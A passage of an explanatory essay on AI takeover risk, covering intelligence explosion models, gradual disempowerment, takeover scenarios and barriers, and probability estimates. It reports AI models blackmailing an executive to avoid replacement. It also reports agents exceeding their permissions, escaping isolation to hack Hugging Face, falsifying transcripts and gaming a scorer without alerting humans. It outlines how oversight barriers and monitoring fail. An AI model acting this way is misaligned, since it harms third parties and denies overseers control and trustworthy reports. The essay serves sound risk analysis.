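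An explosion can get past this limit only if the remaining tenth keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models improvements in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, much as Thorstad says. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a rate of return that has to exceed 1.

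Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, which is barely enough for an explosion. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs across the published evidence, but Tadepalli says the 49 percent is not a probability. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new systems, so it could overstate how easily an explosion occurs.

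Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider how much computing power AI research needs and ask whether algorithms would improve explosively if an AI system could completely replace human AI researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest they would not if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the largest scale, but they already extrapolate from very small ones with some success.

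Time also limits growth, because an improved system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can improve anything else. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and proves that if it cannot fall below some minimum, output stays finite at every date, however big the jump in each cycle. Growth could still be extremely fast. Output that was squared in each cycle would go from 10 to 100 million in three cycles. But a big training run can now take three months or more, and a developer that needed one for every cycle would get about four cycles a year. Improving the same model repeatedly through post-training might shorten the cycle.

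These limits make an overnight leap hard to believe, but a decisive lead may not require one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, guess that an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. Three years is a long time in this field. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds, and by 2026 they could complete some that take hours or days. It is much less clear that such a lead would let one system defeat everyone else combined, especially if its rivals were using strong AI of their own.

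### Power handed over by degrees

AI systems could also gain control slowly, without a sudden lead. In *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a world where people give AI systems more and more important work, such as policing and running companies, and train them on things that can be measured. A system trained to reduce reported crime may discourage people from reporting it, because that is easier than preventing crime. The figures look good, but as the systems grow more sophisticated, human goals gradually lose influence over events, with no single moment at which control passes to AI.

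Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, puts more weight on competition in his "Production Web" scenario. Companies automate one function after another, and their systems trade with each other and maximise output without much regard for what people want. Many people see that things are going wrong, but the companies are profitable, and any that stops will lose to its competitors. The automated economy eventually uses up resources that humans need to live.

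*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gave this kind of process its usual name. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises how it works. In the economy, AI replaces human labour and people lose their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI systems produce a growing share of what people read and watch. In politics, an efficient bureaucracy run by AI no longer depends on citizens taking part. These losses reinforce each other. A government that depends on its people for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, but it would have less reason to do so if machines earned the money and did the fighting.

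This route doesn't require an AI system to want power, so the objections to the power-seeking argument mostly don't apply to it. It assumes instead that people will keep handing over decisions despite signs that they are losing control.

### What each route needs

A 2021 comparison of seven takeover scenarios distinguished them by four variables: the human decisions each scenario depends on, how strong the competitive pressure is to keep using AI, the abilities the AI systems need, and how far people can patch misbehaviour as it appears. The "flash economy" in the table is another of Critch's scenarios, a version of the Production Web that unfolds in months. Christiano wrote three of the others. In one, AI systems learn to make things look good to their supervisors, as when an automated factory colludes with its auditors. In another, systems that have come to seek influence behave well until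 a war or other crisis gives them an opening. "Slow takeoff, one winner" comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Scenario | Human decisions | Competitive pressure | Ability the AI needs | Can people patch misbehaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Build the system, and perhaps release it | Hardly matters after release | Defeat everyone from almost nothing | No time to try |
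| Flash economy | Build the systems and share the technology widely | Enough to get them into use | Defeat opposition from a strong position | Perhaps, but there is little time |
| *What failure looks like*, gradual version | Automate widely and respond poorly to warning signs | Strong | None for a seizure, since people hand over power | To a moderate extent |
| Systems that fool their supervisors | Automate widely and respond poorly to small disasters | Strong, with real efforts to fix errors | Defeat opposition from a strong position | Less well |
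| Production Web | Automate widely and respond poorly to small disasters | Very strong, with little effort to fix errors | Defeat opposition from a strong position | For a while |
| *What failure looks like*, crisis version | Automate widely despite worsening disasters | Strong | Defeat a society already weakened by a crisis | Poorly |
| Slow takeoff, one winner | Concentrate research in one project | A race for the lead | Defeat everyone, including rival AI, with one project's resources | Not in time |

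In the table, the routes that assume a less capable AI assume more failure by society. Brain in a box requires one bad decision and an extremely capable machine. The gradual version of *What failure looks like* doesn't require an AI that can seize control, but companies, voters and regulators must fail to correct the problem for years despite growing evidence. Readers who think institutions usually learn from accidents should find the slow routes less plausible, while those who doubt that intelligence can do much without factories and armies should find the fast route less plausible.

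Each view of institutions has a historical precedent. Governments did not keep using nuclear weapons in every war where doing so might have given them an advantage. By contrast, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than 30 years later. AI looks more like the climate case if its benefits arrive early and its harms arrive late, are hard to trace, and fall on people other than those who profit.

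The routes can also combine, since years of peaceful delegation could make a sudden seizure easier. A system that already runs ports, power stations or military logistics would need less ability to take control by force than one isolated from the outside world.

### How capable are AI systems in late 2026?

The ability to do AI research matters most for the fast route. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote a few percent of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues note that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. This second measure is more informative, because code is only part of research.

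The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For now the gain comes mainly from AI assisting human researchers, and METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts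 of model training.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It is far from certain that it will compound. If the pace doubles and then stays at that level, progress is fast but there is no explosion, and METR's figure is not enough to tell whether each further doubling will come sooner than the last. Researchers and computing power were also increasing in this period, whereas the equation for r applies when they are held fixed. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are likely approaching it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes fully autonomous self-improvement as neither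 achieved nor inevitable.

Persuasion would help on any route, and a system with few resources of its own could hardly do without it. Chan and colleagues warn that people with privileged or secret access to the strongest systems could use them for targeted persuasion of key decision-makers. An AI system seeking power for itself might likewise need to win over only a few well-placed people rather than a whole population.

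### Backlash and barriers

Jedlička argues that in the gradual scenarios described by Kulveit and co-authors and by Kasirzadeh, every feedback loop makes things worse and none provokes resistance that slows the process. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have gone on strike over AI, and many of the workers it now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise. He also doubts that the handover would be uniform, because Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions.

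This is a gap in the slow scenarios, which rely on years of public passivity. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and the machines stayed. His examples therefore make resistance likely, but not its success. Kulveit and co-authors expect a security apparatus strengthened by AI to contain a revolt. Conflict could even help a takeover, since fighting over AI might weaken a society in the way that the crisis version of Christiano's scenario requires.

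Sienicki and Sienicki look for points where a route to catastrophe could be blocked. One illustrative path requires that a system's training goes wrong, tests miss the problem or managers ignore it, limits on the system's access fail, regulators let it run, and attempts to stop it come too late. Even then people might recover. Any one barrier that works can stop this sequence, and the failure of one is weak evidence about the others. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that some routes bypass particular barriers, and that gradual disempowerment may never involve a distinct disaster to contain.

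Several barriers offer much more protection if they fail independently. If five barriers each had a one in ten chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail once in 100,000 cases. If one cause could disable them all, the chance might be nearer one in ten. A company in a hurry, for instance, may weaken several barriers at once by testing less, giving its systems wider access and resisting regulation. If AI systems help to test, monitor and restrain other AI systems, a flaw they share could also weaken several barriers together.

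## Do present AI systems behave as the technical argument predicts?

If the technical argument is right, agents with many different goals should sometimes try to gain access or resources, or to ensure their own survival, without being asked. Present systems are weaker than the ones the argument is about, but researchers can observe their behavior. The evidence comes from staged tests, records of agents doing ordinary work, and an unplanned incident in July 2026.

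### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known staged test is Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic misalignment*. The researchers gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. Each model could read every message and send its own without approval. The emails revealed that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and was going to replace the model with a new system that day. Nobody told the model to threaten Kyle, but in the main version its instructions told it to serve American interests, while Kyle and the new system favoured a global outlook.

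Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Other models did so much less often. GPT-4o blackmailed him in 15 runs, and Llama 4 Maverick never did with this wording.

Comparisons between versions are more informative than these totals. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. In another version, a supposed rival company that shared the model's goal asked for confidential blueprints, and the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in service, so leaking the blueprints could advance its goal but not its survival. All 16 models leaked them in some runs, from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100 percent for three others. This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, since the models did harm almost only as a means to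 a goal.

The goal's content also mattered, as Thorstad would expect. Claude Opus 4 leaked under each of eight goals, but the rate ranged from 84 percent when the goal was to protect individual autonomy to 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first.

One result fits the theory badly. In a version with no assigned goal, the model read in emails that the new system had exactly the same priorities and worked better. An agent that cared only about results should have welcomed the replacement. GPT-4.1 behaved roughly that way, and its blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to zero. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86 of 100 runs. Some models wrote that they doubted the new system really shared their priorities, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Claude's result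 is therefore good evidence that a model may resist replacement, though not that it does so for the reason the theory gives.

### How much can a contrived scene show?

The obvious criticism is that the researchers contrived the scenario to make the models misbehave. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they closed off ethical alternatives by having the emails imply that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was out of reach. Anthropic concedes that putting the affair next to the news of the replacement may have worked like Chekhov's gun, a detail that the audience expects to be used later. An even less realistic version trapped the executive in a server room without enough oxygen and let the model cancel the emergency call. Seven of the ten models in that test cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

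The 96 percent rate measures how often a model blackmails someone when the scenario leaves it no other option, not how often a real office would put it in that position. Still, the models did not simply misunderstand what people wanted, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 37 percent of runs even after the researchers explicitly told it not to use personal affairs as leverage. It also blackmailed him less often when it had written that the scene was a test, so the artificiality may not have inflated the results.

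Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare research on scheming AI with the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory, and that AI researchers risk doing the same. The blackmail study is stronger than anecdote because it used control conditions and hundreds of runs. The warning about human traits applies to it more directly, since a model can write "self-preservation is critical" in one invented scene without having any lasting wish to survive.

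Training has since changed the behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the blackmail as one of several problems found in the Claude 4 family. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the test without blackmailing anyone, and Anthropic now blames the original behaviour on internet text about evil, self-preserving AI. The blackmail should have been harder to remove if instrumental reasoning alone had produced it. But developers can train a model to pass a test they already know about without fixing the wider tendency. In newer simulations, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human proxy.

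### Agents at work inside four companies

METR puts little weight on staged demonstrations. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, instead looked at the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the working text a model writes before it acts), and shared private information about how they used and monitored the agents.

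In the report, METR assessed whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were good at engineering work that is easy to check, and much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

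The best evidence on motive is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which catalogues 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. It excludes tests designed to bring out misbehaviour, so the main objection to the blackmail study does not apply to it. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its bounds and used some deception, and in five the deception could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs.

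The catalogue cannot show how common such behaviour is. Public documents supplied 24 of the cases, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. That may be due as much to Anthropic's openness as to its models' behaviour. METR also allowed companies to withdraw silently and to redact private information, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important. These choices are more likely to have hidden misbehaviour than to have exaggerated it.

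METR found that agents working on hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. Much of this is reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Examples include the agent that put a bucket over its head and a well-known game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Language models usually do it in ways such as finding the answers to a test on a public website. METR counted more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations.

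Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent whose motive is to finish a task, even by cheating, would have a reason to start a rogue deployment only if the deployment helped with the task. In the spring of 2026, it seemed rather unlikely to help.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each task gives an agent a program and a particular weakness in it, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

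OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. Some got past this isolation and found a place to leave messages for one another. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help there, and within hours more than 50 agents were writing in the same place. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers and copied a limited amount of private data.

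These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They attribute about 95 percent of the activity to an unreleased research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th, traced it to its own agents the next day, and said so publicly on the 21st. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. An OpenAI team had already seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May.

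### What were the agents after?

Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal the answers to the test, which early accounts assumed was their aim. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. Hundreds of agents worked on altering the programs under test, falsifying their own transcripts and finding out how the scorer worked. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records from other runs that would help with this.

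The agents were wrong about the scorer. The version OpenAI used did not check how an agent found the flag, so they could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues examined why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons: 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 in credentials or infrastructure that the agents could share, and 21 in helping their peers. The figures are rough because the investigators had only six days on site and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

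The agents' reasoning text shows that they often recognised the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused to take part. In one exchange, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, but none did.

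Some agents also risked failing their own task, or ended their run early, to help the group by sending back information about the scorer. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed to do this after others pressed it.

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples investigators found were small, obvious attempts to fool the automated scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, but a technique that fools a scorer could also mislead a person who later reads the transcript.

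### A misaligned AI or a careless laboratory?

In *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the attack a textbook case of what the theory predicts. Critics had argued that language models made the old argument obsolete, because a model trained to imitate people and play a helpful assistant has no goals of its own. Alexander replies that developers now also train models to succeed at long tasks, which gives them goals based on success. He wrote before the August reports and assumed that the agents wanted the answer key. Their actual goal, fooling a scorer, was just as narrow, so the correction hardly affects his argument.

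OpenAI's later findings support his account of how such goals arise. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their environment, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this reinforcement may have made the model more likely to try similar things in July.

Alexander also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. He puts the July attack in the first group. Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the gap between the two may be small. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her, writing in a personal capacity, as saying the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the reward hacks known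 six months earlier. She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually take over its research. She expected agents to be able to start such a deployment within six months.

Cotra's percentage is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for how close AI is to a takeover. The agents' cooperation was far beyond anything in METR's catalogue, so she has good reason to call the jump large. But the path she describes also requires agents to hide from people for months and to care about keeping the deployment running after their tasks have ended. The July agents made little effort to hide and showed no sign of caring whether the deployment continued. Many of the agents on the message board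 stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside shut them down, and the attack faded.

The events inside OpenAI are harder to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agents reached OpenAI's research cluster after that. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out a lasting rogue deployment from that week, though he doubted there was one.

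Other critics object to describing the incident as a case of rogue machines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented it. She says OpenAI benefits from ascribing autonomy and intent to its models because this excuses the company and makes the product look powerful. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in The National (2026), made a similar point about OpenAI's first statement, writing that if he had committed felony hacking, "my press release would have been written by lawyers, not my marketing team". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem.

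Much of OpenAI's own account supports them. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

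Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why so many tried. If they had stopped when they found their tasks impossible, the same flaws would have done no harm. The cheating was not limited to one careless company's models. Platformer cites a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. Even Ann Dooms, a mathematician who complains that anthropomorphism shields OpenAI's blunders from scrutiny, concludes in a commentary published by her university, VUB, that the company needs a better reward function. A reward function that encourages the wrong behaviour is an alignment problem, and the technical argument starts from that problem.

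The technical argument depends on agents that keep choosing effective means to an end. The July agents did this, whether or not they experienced anything, so Khlaaf's objection to "intent" weakens the argument less than it seems to. Her complaint about OpenAI's engineering is more relevant to the later steps towards a takeover, which often depend on people missing or ignoring warnings. OpenAI's team first saw a message board about six weeks before the attack.

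### Which premises gained support?

The premise that agents will seek access they were never given is much better supported than it was in 2025. Some of the July agents abandoned their own tasks and collected credentials and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. Nobody had designed the test to tempt them into this, although a hacking test does make hacking a more obvious option.

The incident also weakens the reassuring argument that an agent with a short, narrow task, such as booking a flight, has little reason to seek power. If the task is impossible, the agent never has enough power to finish it. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Difficulty can therefore push an agent towards extreme means even when its goal is trivial, unless it has been trained to give up.

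The agents' cooperation is more surprising, because the usual argument does not predict it. An agent that cared only about its own score would have taken what it could from the message board and contributed little. OpenAI suspects that the habit carried over from training in which agents are supposed to work together. The cooperation matters for Tarsney's suggestion that power-seeking would be less likely in a world of strong rivals, since AI agents may not behave as rivals. But the July agents also got in each other's way by ignoring requests to pause and sometimes overwriting each other's work. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and the few others came from the same company, so the incident provides little evidence about cooperation between systems from different developers.

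The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. Claude Opus 4 resisted replacement by a system with the same priorities, while some of the July agents ended their own runs for the benefit of others. Bostrom's theory can explain the second case, because many of those agents had concluded that they could no longer pass, and an agent has no reason to survive for the sake of a goal it can no longer achieve.

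Nothing so far shows that agents have lasting aims of their own or want to rule. In July they readily adopted goals from one another, which is nearly the opposite of the goal preservation on Bostrom's list. The absence of larger ambitions is only moderate evidence, since Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The incident also did not show what an agent does with its extra access after finishing its task, because most of these agents had tasks they could not finish.

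## When would a takeover be an existential catastrophe, and how likely is one?

The technical argument ends with AI systems holding power that people cannot take back. People might then die, live much as they do now, or live better. Writers who treat takeover as an existential risk ask whether the loss of power would be permanent and how bad it would be, and many try to estimate how likely such a loss is.

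### Bostrom's definition and Ord's

Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or would permanently ruin most of what such life could have become. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020) concerns humanity rather than intelligent life more broadly: an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a decline from which human potential could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* quotes him as adding that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

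Both definitions depend on what could otherwise have happened, so a death count alone doesn't show whether a disaster is existential. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, but Europe recovered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's people, and keeps "existential" for those that allow no recovery. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom similarly distinguished endurable from terminal harm, and one of his examples of terminal harm to a single person was a life sentence in prison. The prisoner may be healthy and well fed but has lost most of what they could have done with their life.

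The definitions also require a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about a world run by machines and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe.

Even the word "potential" is ambiguous. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to judge an event by its prospects at the time or by how things turn out, and whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a very good future, worth 100, and otherwise gets nothing. AI systems then take power, and the chance of the good future falls to 5 percent. The expected value drops from 50 to 5, which looks like a catastrophe at the time. But the best possible future is still worth 100, so in that sense no potential has been lost. Someone who judges by results would have to wait, and would conclude that there had been no catastrophe if the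 good future came about after all.

### Hard cases

Suppose AI systems ruled for forty years and then broke down, and people regained control. The harm would be endurable in Bostrom's sense, however many lives it ruined. Judged by expected value, the start of AI rule could still have been an existential catastrophe, because recovery was so unlikely at that point. Expected value is more useful for deciding whether to run such a risk, because nobody can know the outcome in advance.

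It is harder to classify a takeover in which an AI seizes power against people's wishes but then governs so well that almost everyone is richer, healthier and freer in private life. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, would say that humanity had survived. For them, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. They leave out "mere loss of control", in which AI systems rule politically but people keep a good deal of personal freedom.

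Bales discusses several views of when power over someone amounts to domination. On one view, it is domination unless the ruler uses it in order to benefit that person, so a machine that kept people content only because contented people cause less trouble would dominate them. On a second view, power is not domination if the person in fact benefits, whatever the ruler's motive. On a stricter view, just being able to interfere at will is domination, even if the ruler never does.

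A benevolent machine that ruled permanently would be more worrying than a benevolent king, because a king dies and his subjects can hope for better laws under the next one. A permanent ruler installed in 1700 with the ordinary values of its makers might well have kept slavery. A ruler that left people free to correct mistakes of that size probably would not have decisive power. If people were not free to correct them, the world could be very pleasant and still fall far short of what it might have become.

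Bales also imagines people keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The systems might allow this because they cared a little about people, or because people still had weapons that made Earth not worth seizing. Humans could flourish while having no say in nearly all of what happened afterwards. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go will find little wrong with this, but anyone who thinks humanity's potential lay mostly beyond Earth will see an almost total loss, unless the machines did something good with the galaxy.

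People without power may not survive for long, either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a world where robots have gained legal rights and become the main workers, customers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to matter. Most of them starve within a few years of the end of large-scale farming, though nobody set out to kill them.

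Bales thinks the outcome depends heavily on how ambitious the AI systems' goals are. A system whose only goal is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute gains nothing from running civilisation. One built to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could find a use for every resource there is. Bales also doubts that AI systems would have reason to rule people for long. Weak systems could not do it, and very strong ones would need neither human labour nor protection from human interference, so only systems in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two would benefit. Even they might gain more from trade than from force, as countries often do. But even with no reason to rule people, a system with unlimited aims could take the land and energy they live on.

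Bostrom's and Ord's definitions differ on whether it is an existential catastrophe if humans die out and AI systems go on to live well. Under Ord's definition it plainly is. Under Bostrom's it may not be, because intelligent life from Earth has survived, and its potential may be intact if the AI systems' lives are good enough. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly. Bales considers a milder case, in which AI systems with moral status outnumber people and have most of the influence. He writes that this might be a just arrangement once such systems exist, but that it does not follow that people should want to bring it about. The same applies more strongly if everyone now alive has to die first.

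### One blow or many

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe can happen gradually, rejecting Ord's view that it must be a single decisive moment. She accepts that there is a decisive path but adds an accumulative one, where earlier disruptions weaken society so much that a modest shock can trigger the catastrophe.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals have turned household devices into networks for attacking power grids. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, and distrust from years of disinformation hampers every attempt to restore order. Countries busy with their own crises cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She calls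 this the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms, such as manipulation and surveillance.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is much more convincing as an account of how AI could cause a very great disaster than of how it could cause an existential one. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh responds that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis becomes a global one. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Survivors would have to be unable to rebuild, even over centuries, and the scenario gives little reason to expect that.

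The MISTER scenario ends in an existential catastrophe from AI but not an AI takeover, because neither humans nor machines rule at the end. It differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which institutions keep working but people lose their influence over them. A probability of existential catastrophe from AI therefore covers more than takeover, which matters when reading the surveys.

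### Six premises multiplied

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the best-known calculation specifically about takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
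| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

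Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for takeovers that do not exactly fit the premises. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Small changes in the premises are enough to produce most of that change. Raising the first five estimates to 73, 90, 45, 73 and 45 percent gives an overall probability of about 9 percent. If people do build and use these systems, as leading companies intend, the remaining four estimates multiply to just under 10 percent.

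The last row contains the value judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. Carlsmith's 95 percent implies that a benevolent ruler or flourishing successors are unlikely. Someone who thought those outcomes as likely as bad ones would assign that row about 50 percent and get 2.7 percent overall, even if they agreed with Carlsmith about everything the machines would do.

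### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues start from survival. They argue that humanity has four main ways to avoid destruction by AI, and that it needs only one of them to work:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
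- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each of these survival stories has a difficulty. The money and talent going into AI are reasons to doubt a technical plateau, and even human-level systems might be dangerous enough if there were millions of them. A ban would have to last for the thousands of years the paper considers, even though every country and company would gain by breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues think the best chance of a ban is to use accidents to win support for it. Even fairly harmless AI systems could come into conflict with people over resources or over people's efforts to control them. Oversight must also become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

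The probability of destruction is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through the fourth. If each of these chances is 50 percent, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 percent. If each is 90 percent, it is about 66 percent. A strong optimist who puts each at 10 percent gets one in ten thousand.

Cappelen and colleagues consider that last position unreasonable, and they show how much confidence even a moderate position requires. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. If they fail, alignment and oversight together must have more than a 75 percent chance of success to keep the total risk below 5 percent.

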